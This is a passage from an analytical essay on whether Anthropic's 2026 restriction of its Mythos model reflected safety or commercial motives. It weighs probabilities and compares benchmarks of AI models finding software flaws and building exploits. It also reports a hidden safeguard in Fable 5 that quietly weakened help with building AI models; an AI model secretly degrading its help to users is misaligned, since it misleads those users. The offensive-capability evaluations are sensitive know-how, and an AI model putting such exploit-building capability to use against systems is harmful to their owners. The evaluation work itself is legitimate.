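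The main objection is that the figure of 60 percent makes little commercial sense. A company that withholds what its rivals sell loses customers to them, and it gains no exclusive power, because the rivals already have the capability. Rivals can also take advantage quickly. In June 2026, the day after the US government's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. R Street Institute puts it within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of their price. Zhipu's founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction of certain models. Anthropic had not chosen that interruption, but a voluntary one would also have sent customers to Zhipu.

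Anthropic's conduct before its IPO also suggests that restrictions put customers off. In September it said that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often, and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described this message as commercially friendly, at a time when OpenAI was limiting the release of its Astra model. Better filters may account for part of the change, since they interrupt fewer harmless questions, but Anthropic still advertised the reduction while trying to win customers.

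If an advantage-seeker would restrict a matched capability only 20 percent of the time, the odds become 2 × (0.3 ÷ 0.2) = 3, or 3 to 1 in favor of a safety motive. The restriction now makes a safety motive more likely, even though the capability is just as available elsewhere. Only the assumption about how a restriction brings advantage has changed.

Restricting a unique capability is only weak evidence that a company is motivated by safety. A company with that motive would probably restrict a dangerous capability that nobody else had, say 90 percent of the time. But a company seeking an advantage would also have the most to gain from exclusivity then, and might restrict it 80 percent of the time. If the odds in favour of a safety motive were 2 to 1 beforehand, the restriction would raise them only to 2.25 to 1.

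| Situation | Chance of restricting if moved by safety | Chance of restricting if moved by advantage | Odds of safety to advantage, starting from 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matched, and restricting brings publicity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 to 1 |
| Capability matched, and restricting loses customers | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 to 1 |
| Capability unique | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.25 to 1 |

The 80 percent figure may be too high, because the only seller of a valuable product can often earn more by selling it widely at a high price than by holding it back. At 50 percent the odds would be 3.6 to 1, which is better for the company but still far from proof.

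Finding a match can therefore count heavily against the restricting company if the critics are right about publicity, while finding no match does little to clear it. The test works as the critics intend only if a match lowers a safety-minded company's chance of restricting by a larger proportion than it lowers an advantage-seeker's. In the invented figures, the safety-minded company's chance falls by two-thirds, from 0.9 to 0.3. If the advantage-seeker's chance falls only from 0.8 to 0.6, restricting a matched capability is evidence of advantage-seeking. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.2, restricting a matched capability is better evidence of a safety motive than restricting a unique one.

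Uncertainty about what the company believed weakens the inference further. Suppose the observer later learns that the capability was matched, but thinks there was only a 25 percent chance that the company knew. On the critics' figures, the probability that a safety-minded company would have restricted it is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.75. For an advantage-seeker, it is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.75. Because the two probabilities are equal, the restriction leaves the odds on the company's motive at 2 to 1.

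A company can be motivated by both safety and advantage, though the argument so far treats them as rivals. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety reasons, which also happen to suit its business. He accepts that the cautious release of Mythos was justified, and he worries more about people who are sure of their own good intentions than about liars. If he is right, both motives favored the same decision in April, and no calculation based on that decision could separate them.

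### How a restriction could bring advantage

Critics have suggested several ways a company might profit from restricting its own model. Only some of these would still work once somebody else has the capability.

The motive most often suggested is publicity. *Release tension* (2026), an Economist article from the week after the announcement, called exclusivity a powerful marketing tool. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first list of Glasswing members, and within days the board of an Asian lender had called in its chief executive to explain how the lender could join too.

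Restricting a model can still work as publicity when other models match its capabilities, because the effect depends on what customers believe. A bank's board is unlikely to know what a security firm can do with several free models and the right prompts. The publicity works much less well if a famous rival openly sells the same thing. The evidence from April shows that the restriction made people want the model, but not that Anthropic restricted it for that purpose. Anthropic also did not fully choose the timing. *The Day After Mythos*, a newsletter article, says that a misconfigured publishing system had leaked details of the model at the end of March, so Anthropic would have had to explain its plans in any case.

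A restriction might also benefit a company by keeping competitors from imitating its model. Companies like Anthropic do face this threat. In Thompson's pessimistic case for the leading laboratories, they spend tens of billions of dollars on models that others, mostly in China, then distill and give away. According to Stout, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

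The clearest evidence of this mechanism in 2026 is a safeguard in Fable 5 that made the model worse at helping people build advanced language models. According to the system card passage quoted by Stratechery, the safeguard would apply to work such as designing large training systems, and users would not be told. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The Stimson Center's account says the hidden downgrade applied to distillation, but the system card says users would see those downgrades. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, called the secrecy "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon made the limit visible.

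Anthropic gave a safety reason for this limit too, saying it did not want to speed up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It also noted that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Because the same act would both hinder a competitor and slow a dangerous race, the limit is poor evidence for either motive, although hiding it from paying customers was hard to justify under both. Once an equally good open-weight model exists, the commercial reason for such a limit mostly disappears, because competitors can learn from that model instead.

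A company can also restrict a model to reserve scarce computing capacity for its largest customers. Fortune suggested in an April article on Anthropic's upcoming IPO that the limited release might strengthen the company's standing with enterprise customers. A matching capability elsewhere reduces this advantage only partly, because a large company may prefer to buy from a supplier it already uses, with support and a contract, even when it could run a free model itself.

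Thompson predicts that Anthropic will increasingly restrict direct access to its models, which other companies use to build their own products, and offer the capabilities in its own applications instead, giving safety as the reason. It would then compete with the software companies that are now its customers. He also notes that with Fable, Anthropic introduced a rule that it keeps all usage data for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had promised to keep none. Anthropic said it needed the data to prevent people from getting around the safeguards and would not train on it. Thompson suspects that it eventually will train on the data because it is so valuable. So far, the rule seems to have hurt Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz lists it among the possible reasons why the company's revenue growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter.

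### Motives that are neither safety nor advantage

The argument also assumes that if safety was not the reason for a restriction, advantage was. But a company may instead restrict a model because it has no choice or wants to protect itself.

Scarce computing power is the best-supported alternative explanation in the case of Mythos. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Richard Whaling, lead researcher at the security company Charlemagne Labs, who shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the hardware to offer so large a model to everyone. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that the accusation had grown louder by May. Anthropic's services had become notoriously unreliable, and outside analysts were questioning how big the advance was. Anthropic said its reasons were purely about safety.

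In June it offered Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model, to business customers and paying subscribers. Either it had found more capacity in two months or capacity had not been the main obstacle. Whaling's view, which allows for both reasons at once, seems the most plausible. A hardware shortage would have made a sincere safety decision easier, because a company that cannot serve everyone gives up less by choosing caution.

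A shortage of this kind would change the calculation. Suppose the observer starts with odds of 2 to 1 to 1 for safety, advantage and scarce hardware. The chance that the company would restrict a matched capability is 0.3 if its motive is safety and 0.2 if it is advantage, as in the objection, and 0.8 if it lacks the hardware. Multiplying the odds by these chances gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, so the chance that hardware was the main reason is 50 percent, with 37.5 percent for safety and 12.5 percent for advantage. The company's safety explanation would probably be false, but the critics' explanation, advantage, would be the least likely of the three.

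Fear of legal liability also leads companies to restrict matched capabilities. Someone harmed with the help of a company's model can sue, and the existence of similar models may be a weak defence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning in the prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The law was unsettled, and in April OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills in Illinois on who should be liable for such a catastrophe (Munis, 2026). None of this shows that liability influenced the decision on Mythos. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, and Anthropic's list took up about 94 of some 300 pages. But the worry was real enough to explain some caution, even without concern for strangers or a plan to beat competitors.

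Governments can also press a company to restrict its models. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post, discusses reports that OpenAI would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of enterprise customers because the Trump administration had asked it to. Officials would approve the customers case by case. If a rival had sold an equally capable model that week, this would have been little evidence of OpenAI's motive, since OpenAI was complying with a request. The post still describes the episode as great marketing for the industry, but its greater concern is that the government might use such delays to shape what models tell people about the world.

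Anthropic had already faced consequences for refusing the government. In February, President Trump announced that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. But the government wanted fewer limits on the models in that case, so the dispute does not suggest that officials were behind the decision to withhold Mythos two months later.

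### Withholding a model and seeking rules for others

A company can also gain by supporting rules that bind its competitors, which works differently from withholding a model. Critics of AI regulation fear this mechanism most. The best-known account of it is *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), in which the American economist Bruce Yandle drew on his time as a government economist to explain why businesses sometimes want regulation. His historical examples go back to the London weavers, who got a rule about cloth into Magna Carta.

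The title refers to laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained customers when legal shops had to close. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons. Cafe Hayek (2025), an economics blog, quotes Yandle as writing that industry and labour want protection from competition and technological change, and that a carefully made regulation can provide it while seeming to serve only the public.

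The bootleggers profited because the law closed other people's shops. A bootlegger who stopped selling his own whiskey would only have sent his customers to another seller. Similarly, a company that withholds its model while others sell an equal one loses business to them, though it could gain business by persuading the government to ban theirs. A matched capability therefore gives a company seeking advantage less reason to withhold its own model and more reason to seek a ban on others, because its rivals now have a competing product.

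Once others have the capability, restraint by one company no longer achieves much, so someone motivated by safety also has more reason to seek a general rule. Lobbying for one is therefore not proof of bad faith, and Yandle's theory does not imply that it is. His Baptists were sincere, and the law's effect on drinking did not depend on who else supported it. It is more useful to ask whom a rule would bind and whether it would reduce the harm its supporters describe.

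The rules that AI companies supported in 2026 mostly do not fit the simple pattern. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a state bill requiring outside auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. As Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* points out, the bill applied only to the very largest developers, so it would have raised costs for the companies endorsing it and spared their smaller competitors. In September, OpenAI backed four Californian safety bills, a strategy that Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, called a regulatory moat, meaning a legal barrier that keeps competitors out. But the national rules OpenAI was seeking at the same time would have exempted startups and open-weight models, the competitors such a barrier would most need to stop.

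Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law, which leaked in October, drew the opposite complaint. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought this was much weaker than a competing bill in Congress and saw business interests winning out over safety. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted to become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this reply inadequate because a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.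 The draft gives some reason to doubt how much Anthropic would give up for safety, but it gives little support to the theory that the company exaggerates dangers to get its rivals banned, since a high threshold would protect their models too.

A ban on open-weight models would be much closer to the bootleggers' case. Stout argues that it would legally protect a small group of American companies from competition. It would also do little to keep the models from criminals, who could hold on to copies they had already downloaded, while law-abiding businesses would have to buy from the companies that remained. If one of those companies campaigned for such a ban, its safety argument would deserve more suspicion than if it were only withholding its own model.

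## When two models count as having the same capability

A capability counts as matched only if another model has it with similar reliability, autonomy and cost, all of which matter to an attacker. A model that usually fails is a poor substitute if each failure may alert the victim. A model that needs an expert to show it where to look is of little use to someone without one. Many petty criminals could not afford a model that costs thousands of dollars per attack.

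Testers also rarely compare models without a scaffold, the set of tools, prompts and checking steps that help a model do a task. A weak model in a good scaffold can beat a strong model in a poor one, so a tester who changes the model and the scaffold at once cannot tell which made the difference.

A fair comparison gives both models the same task, starting information and amount of effort. It counts false alarms and costs as well as successes, and it uses the version of the model that the company restricted. Hardly any of the comparisons cited for or against Anthropic in 2026 met all these conditions, which is largely why they seemed to contradict one another.

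### AISLE's experiment with small models

Critics of the Mythos restriction relied most on a test by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes the test. Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the piece of code that contained each one, and gave these pieces to eight small or open-weight models with some explanation of the context. Each model got a single question and no tools.

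One piece of code contained the FreeBSD flaw for which Mythos Preview had written a working attack. Fort told the models that the code handled data from the network and that the sender controlled a particular length. All eight noticed that the program could copy in more data than it had room for. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

Fort then told the models which protections were missing and asked how someone might exploit the flaw. They picked the right general technique. He also told them that the attack was too large to deliver in one go. Mythos Preview had solved this problem by splitting the attack into 15 parts. None of the small models thought of that, although several proposed other solutions that Fort found plausible but did not test.

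A 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was much harder, because it depends on how the program compares very large numbers. Fort's question hinted at this. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss recovered the full chain of reasoning, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it. The other six models missed the central point. One of them, Qwen3 32B, had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the OpenBSD code robust.

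In a separate exercise, Fort gave more than 25 models a short program that seems to put a user's input into a database command but discards it. The correct answer is that nobody can attack it as it stands. Several small models got this right and many larger ones got it wrong, and Fort concluded that skill in security is "jagged", meaning it does not rise smoothly with a model's size or price. But AISLE first ran this test in May 2025, and Anthropic's best public model passed it by April 2026. The exercise also came from a well-known collection that the models had almost certainly seen in training. Fort did not test Mythos Preview, so the exercise cannot support a comparison with it.

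The most damaging result came two days after the announcement. A reader, Chase Brower, had given one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the check with six models, running each three times on the flawed code and three times on the repaired code. All six were right about the flawed code every time, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code gave the wrong answer. Only the larger gpt-oss was right in every run.

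False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose one function in 1,000 contains a serious flaw. A model that flags that function and two thirds of the others would produce 667 reports, only one of them correct. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms than a repaired function that still looks like the flawed one. Even so, a model can score perfectly on a test made up only of flawed code by calling everything flawed.

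Fort acknowledged that his tests did not show that open models could find the flaw and turn it into an attack by themselves. Because he gave the models the right function, their results were an upper limit on what they would achieve in an unaided search. He also had not let them run code or use tools, which may have held them back. He claimed only that the ability to find flaws was much less exclusive than Anthropic's announcement implied, and he did not deny that Mythos was highly capable.

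He also argued that defenders need to find and repair flaws far more often than they need to build attacks. That is a good reason for a software company to try cheap models, but it is less relevant to the restriction, which was mainly about attacks.

### What the models knew at the start

A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding the needle in a haystack. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested how much this mattered in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave the same two flaws to three leading closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and to DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, which it classed as open-source. Each model had eight attempts, and the prompt simply asked it to find the vulnerability without describing it.

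When the models had to read the whole file, they did badly. In 40 attempts at the FreeBSD flaw, only two, both by GPT-5.4, named the right function as the main finding. Opus 4.6 got to it in seven of eight attempts, but only after reporting something else. In 40 attempts at the OpenBSD flaw, the models named the right function first once, and that answer explained only part of the problem.

In Semgrep's tests, the three closed models described the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts when they received only the relevant function, without any hint about what the flaw was. No model gave the exact extent of the overflow, which Semgrep required for its top score. Semgrep's conclusion that none of the models could find the two flaws without extremely revealing hints is therefore too strong for the FreeBSD flaw. It is better supported for the OpenBSD flaw, which Opus 4.6 explained fully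 in only one of eight attempts even when it saw just the function.

So most of the difficulty in finding the FreeBSD flaw was knowing where to look, and a scaffold can remove that difficulty by having the model look everywhere. Fort tested this with a simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, searches the file for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times to weed out false alarms. The larger gpt-oss model, given the whole file, found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs and did not report it in any of three runs on the repaired code. The smaller model found it in two of three runs and also did not report it in the repaired code. Self-review removed most of the false alarms that had spoiled the first experiment.

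Fort then ran the scanner on the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's smallest closed models. It flagged hundreds of possible bugs. He and his colleagues examined the best 30 to 40 candidates with help from stronger coding assistants and found several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. All of this work, including a similar scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost less than $100 in model fees. Fort noted that Anthropic had quoted a price in the tens of thousands of dollars.

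This is much better evidence for the critics than the original experiment, because nobody pointed the models to the right function. But Fort did not claim that the scanner had rediscovered the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and he expected it to miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system had found in the OpenSSL encryption library. Also, Mythos Preview had to find the FreeBSD flaw when nobody knew it was there, while AISLE designed the scanner after that flaw had become public and tuned its prompts for memory errors of that general kind.

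Vidoc's test, which critics cited alongside AISLE's, used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with a free coding tool, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Both models are closed, although R Street Institute described the results as the work of several older open-weight models. The test therefore supports a weaker claim about what is available to attackers than a test of open-weight models would.

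### How far towards a working attack

The best comparison of models' ability to build attacks is *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), by two security researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. They tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. They gave every model a description of each flaw and its fix, so the models did not have to find the flaws themselves, and recorded how far each model got towards taking control.

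The evaluation grades exploitation by how much control the model gains. At the lowest level, the model reaches the flawed code and makes the program misbehave. At higher levels, it gains limited control inside a sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage. At the highest level, it escapes the sandbox and runs code of its own choosing. Automatic checks confirm each level using secrets that change on every run, so a model cannot pass by guessing or by claiming success. All the models used the same scaffold and had three tries at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per try. Each turn is one round of thinking followed by one tool use.

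| Model | Triggered the flaw (of 41) | Limited control inside the sandbox (of 41) | Ran its own code (of 41) | Average cost of one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding tool | 31 | 20 | 1 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | $28 |
| GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | 13 | 3 | 0 | $6 |
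| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 16 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 in the first column, which many people would call comparable, but by 18 to 0 in the column for running its own code. Older security tests often counted a crash as success, so they could not have detected most of this difference. The open-weight models, which matter most to the critics' argument, did not come close to completing an attack.

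The scaffold made some difference. When Lee and Brumley added prompts that coached the models partway through, GPT-5.5 gained limited control over 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. A scaffold that helps one model can therefore hinder another, so testing every model with the same scaffold may understate what some can do. But none of the scaffolds they tried brought any public model close to Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues reported a week later that Mythos Preview had reached the top level for 21 flaws across coached and uncoached runs combined. The only other model on the public scoreboard to reach that level had done so for two flaws, with a proprietary scaffold.

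On cost per success, however, the two models look about equal. Each had three tries at each of 41 flaws, or 123 tries. At roughly $204 a try, Mythos Preview cost about $25,000 and exploited 18 flaws, or about $1,400 per flaw. At about $10 a try, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's tool cost about $1,230 and exploited one.

That equality is weak evidence because it rests on a single success. It also gives no reason to think that spending another $21,000 on GPT-5.5 would produce 17 more successes. The weaker models often got stuck with plenty of turns left, so more time might not have helped them. Cost per success is useful for comparing two models that can both do a task, but an attacker who needs to exploit a particular flaw has to know whether the cheaper model can do it at all.

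### The measure of effort

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 in May and got three different answers from the same set of tests. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a benchmark built from web applications with known vulnerabilities. A model passed only if it found a vulnerability and proved it could act on it. Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when both could read the source code.

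Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depended on how Ziegler measured effort. The lead was fairly small when both models could take the same number of actions, but very large when both could write the same amount of text, because Mythos Preview needed far fewer words to reach the answer. However, Anthropic charged about five times as much per word for Mythos Preview as for an Opus model. When Ziegler gave both models the same budget in dollars, Mythos Preview was no longer the best, and he concluded that running GPT-5.5 for longer was often the better choice.

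All three measures are legitimate. Money is probably the right one for a criminal group choosing between models for routine attacks on websites. Someone who has to break in before a defender repairs the flaw may care more about speed. For an amateur, how much expert guidance a model needs may matter more than money or speed, but XBOW's testers were professionals using their own carefully built tools.

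A time limit can also distort a comparison. ExploitGym, another benchmark that Cheng and colleagues describe, gives each model two hours to build an attack from a known flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 of 898 flaws and Opus 4.6 with 15. Lee and Brumley object that some models took about eight times as many turns as others in that time, partly because some companies' computers respond faster. They therefore limited turns instead. Speed alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap between two models from the same company, but a small gap between models from different companies could easily result from the time limit.

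### Network attacks and the version of the model

A comparison by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did the most to undermine the idea that Mythos Preview had a long lead. AISI had built a simulated attack on a company's computer network that takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, it reported that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

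On May 13, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cited AISI's work and noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. The post added that a smaller, cheaper model was "also just as good" if the user supplied more scaffolding. Both claims of parity go beyond the network test, in which a model moves through a simulated network that is deliberately weak, undefended, and already accessible to it. Finding unknown flaws in well-tested software and getting past Chrome's protections are different skills, so models that tie on the network test may not tie on those.

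The tie between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did not last. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, that no model had completed before. According to Epoch AI, the April comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic gave the newer one to Project Glasswing members. People who called GPT-5.5 an equal because of the first result were therefore comparing it with a model that Anthropic had already improved by the time it announced the restriction.

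With only ten attempts per model, 3 successes against 2 is almost no evidence that one model is better. A result of 6 against 3 is weak evidence by itself, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance. The second simulation and ExploitBench show a gap in the same direction, which makes it more likely that the difference is real.

How much the gap matters depends on whether an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance. The weaker model is therefore nearly as useful against a victim who notices nothing, but only half as useful if the victim reacts to the first failed attempt. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and did not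 penalise a model for setting off alarms, so it resembled the case where the gap matters least.

Epoch AI tried to settle the question in June by combining about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three (1 to 5 months), so the ranges overlap. Epoch also explained that many tests had shown a tie because several of the older benchmarks had become too easy, and both models scored near the maximum. Newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench showed the gap.

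That index mostly measures how well models build attacks. Epoch had no hard benchmark for finding flaws, so it relied on what had happened since the launch. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The timing suggests that Mythos had an effect, but extra spending on searches may explain much of the rise. Epoch saw stronger evidence that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, partly because the model could check a suspected flaw by building an attack.

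The evidence from the spring of 2026 suggests that no public model matched Mythos Preview at building attacks on well-protected software. On weakly defended networks and ordinary websites, GPT-5.5 seems to have been close enough that many attackers would have done about as well without Mythos. Mythos probably had a real but modest advantage in finding flaws, and a good scaffold around cheaper models could make up much of it. Stronger open-weight models arrived later in the year, but they don't show what was available in April.

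### curl and Firefox

Both sides also pointed to results on real software. The critics' favourite example was curl, a data transfer program that runs on more than twenty billion devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, published in May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), described a scan that someone with access to Mythos Preview had run for him. The scan covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", as far as he could tell from one project.

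Evidence from Firefox supports the opposite conclusion. Mozilla, which develops the browser, fixed 423 security bugs in it in April 2026 and credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of them. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla considered the model as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

Neither result compares two models. Nobody gave an earlier model the same Firefox code and budget at the same time, so we can't tell from the 271 fixes how many of those bugs GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6 would have found. At curl, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that those tools had easier bugs to find. Searching last therefore puts a model at a disadvantage, while a model that searches first gets credit for flaws that any of its rivals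 would have caught.

Curl still had a number of undiscovered flaws, so a shortage of them does not explain the poor result. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium and 14 of low severity, SecurityWeek reported. AISLE (2026) had found six of them after the Mythos scan, including one that was 25 years old, while researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were credited with one each.

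Something similar happened in August, when Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool showed an empty list. AISLE then sent him 29 reports, and within days his team confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. This was an unusually clean test, because Stenberg had published the other tools' results before AISLE began and his team, not AISLE, decided which reports were valid. AISLE also missed some vulnerabilities. By October curl had another 22 to fix, one serious enough that the project brought its release forward, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

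These results are good evidence that AISLE's system can find flaws that Mythos misses. They are weaker evidence on whether a cheaper model matches Mythos, because the system combines several models with AISLE's own methods, and AISLE does not say which models found the six flaws. An attacker cannot download the full system, although the simple scanner from Fort's second test is free. None of the work on curl tested whether a model could build an attack.

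The curl team's experience also shows how much the count of false alarms depends on who judges the reports. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the problem it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, but the team counted only 11 percent as vulnerabilities. The project had recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, which accounts for part of the difference. Anthropic does not say which model the service uses, so these figures cannot be compared directly with those from May.

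### Who made the comparisons

Nearly everyone who compared these models had a commercial interest. AISLE's business depends on customers believing that a well-designed system matters more than the model inside it, and Fort concluded that it does. Cohere, which develops its own language models, bought AISLE in November 2026. Schneier, who cited AISLE's tests when he questioned Anthropic's claims, advises AISLE. That bears on his neutrality here, although his scepticism about corporate publicity long predates 2026.

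Anthropic gains from the belief that its model is uniquely powerful, and it produced some of the evidence itself. It ran its own models on ExploitBench and sent the results to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. They published the full records of the runs for the public models but not for Mythos Preview, so outsiders cannot check the most important number. Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, a security company. XBOW sells the kind of tools that it found Mythos Preview needed around it, and XBOW (2026) has written that GPT-5.5 helps power its product. Semgrep found that models did better when conventional software first narrowed the search, and admitted that this result was not unwelcome.

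None of this makes the results false. Fort published the test on repaired code even though it made his first experiment look bad, and Ziegler praised Mythos Preview even though his company relied on a competing model. Their stakes in the outcome are still a good reason to prefer tests with independent judgments of success. Curl's developers judged AISLE's reports, and ExploitBench checks attacks automatically. AISI's results carry extra weight because it had no product to promote, but it still needed the companies that made the models to give it access.

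Restricting Mythos Preview made it harder to compare independently with other models. XBOW, AISI, Lee and Brumley, and Stenberg all depended on Anthropic for access to the model or for results from it. A critic without that access could test only the other models, as AISLE did in April. If Anthropic had wanted outsiders to check whether other models matched its own, it could have let a few independent teams run the same tests on all of them before the announcement and publish whatever they found.

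## When a capability counts as available elsewhere

A critic who points to an equally capable model still has to show that someone could use it for an attack. In May 2026, anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview on several hacking tests. But OpenAI ran the model on its own computers, so the company could block requests and close accounts. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model faces neither obstacle, though some of these models need computers that few people can afford.

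### Four grades of availability

| How people get the model | Example from 2026 | What an attacker has to overcome | Can the developer cut off access later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, on general sale with safeguards | GPT-5.5 | Filters, refusals and account bans | Yes |
| Closed, for vetted users only | Claude Mythos 5 | The vetting, or the security of someone who passed it | Yes |
| Open-weight, needs costly hardware | Kimi K3 | The price of data-centre computers, bought or rented | No |
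| Open-weight, cheap to run | GLM-5.3 Flash | Very little | No |

The hacking scores that critics quote for closed models may be higher than anything a customer could achieve. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that testers switched off the system-level safeguards of GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 when measuring their capabilities. These safeguards, which include filters outside the model itself, are on in the public versions of such models, so a customer who asked GPT-5.5 for an exploit would probably get less than its score suggests.

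Epoch AI reports a related argument from sceptics, who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. OpenAI's safeguards may have worked, attackers may have been slow to adopt the model, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared. The absence of a catastrophe is consistent with all three explanations, and it is little evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model without safeguards.

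A rival model with safeguards supports a milder criticism, that Anthropic could have sold its own model with safeguards instead of withholding it. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June. It said that in April it didn't yet have safeguards it trusted, a claim outsiders couldn't easily check.

When two models have the same capability and both are restricted to vetted users, the second model changes even less for attackers, who have to pass a company's checks either way. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploiting flaws. Having a second supplier mainly helps defenders, since a hospital or software company that one supplier turns down can apply to the other, and neither company alone decides who gets the capability.

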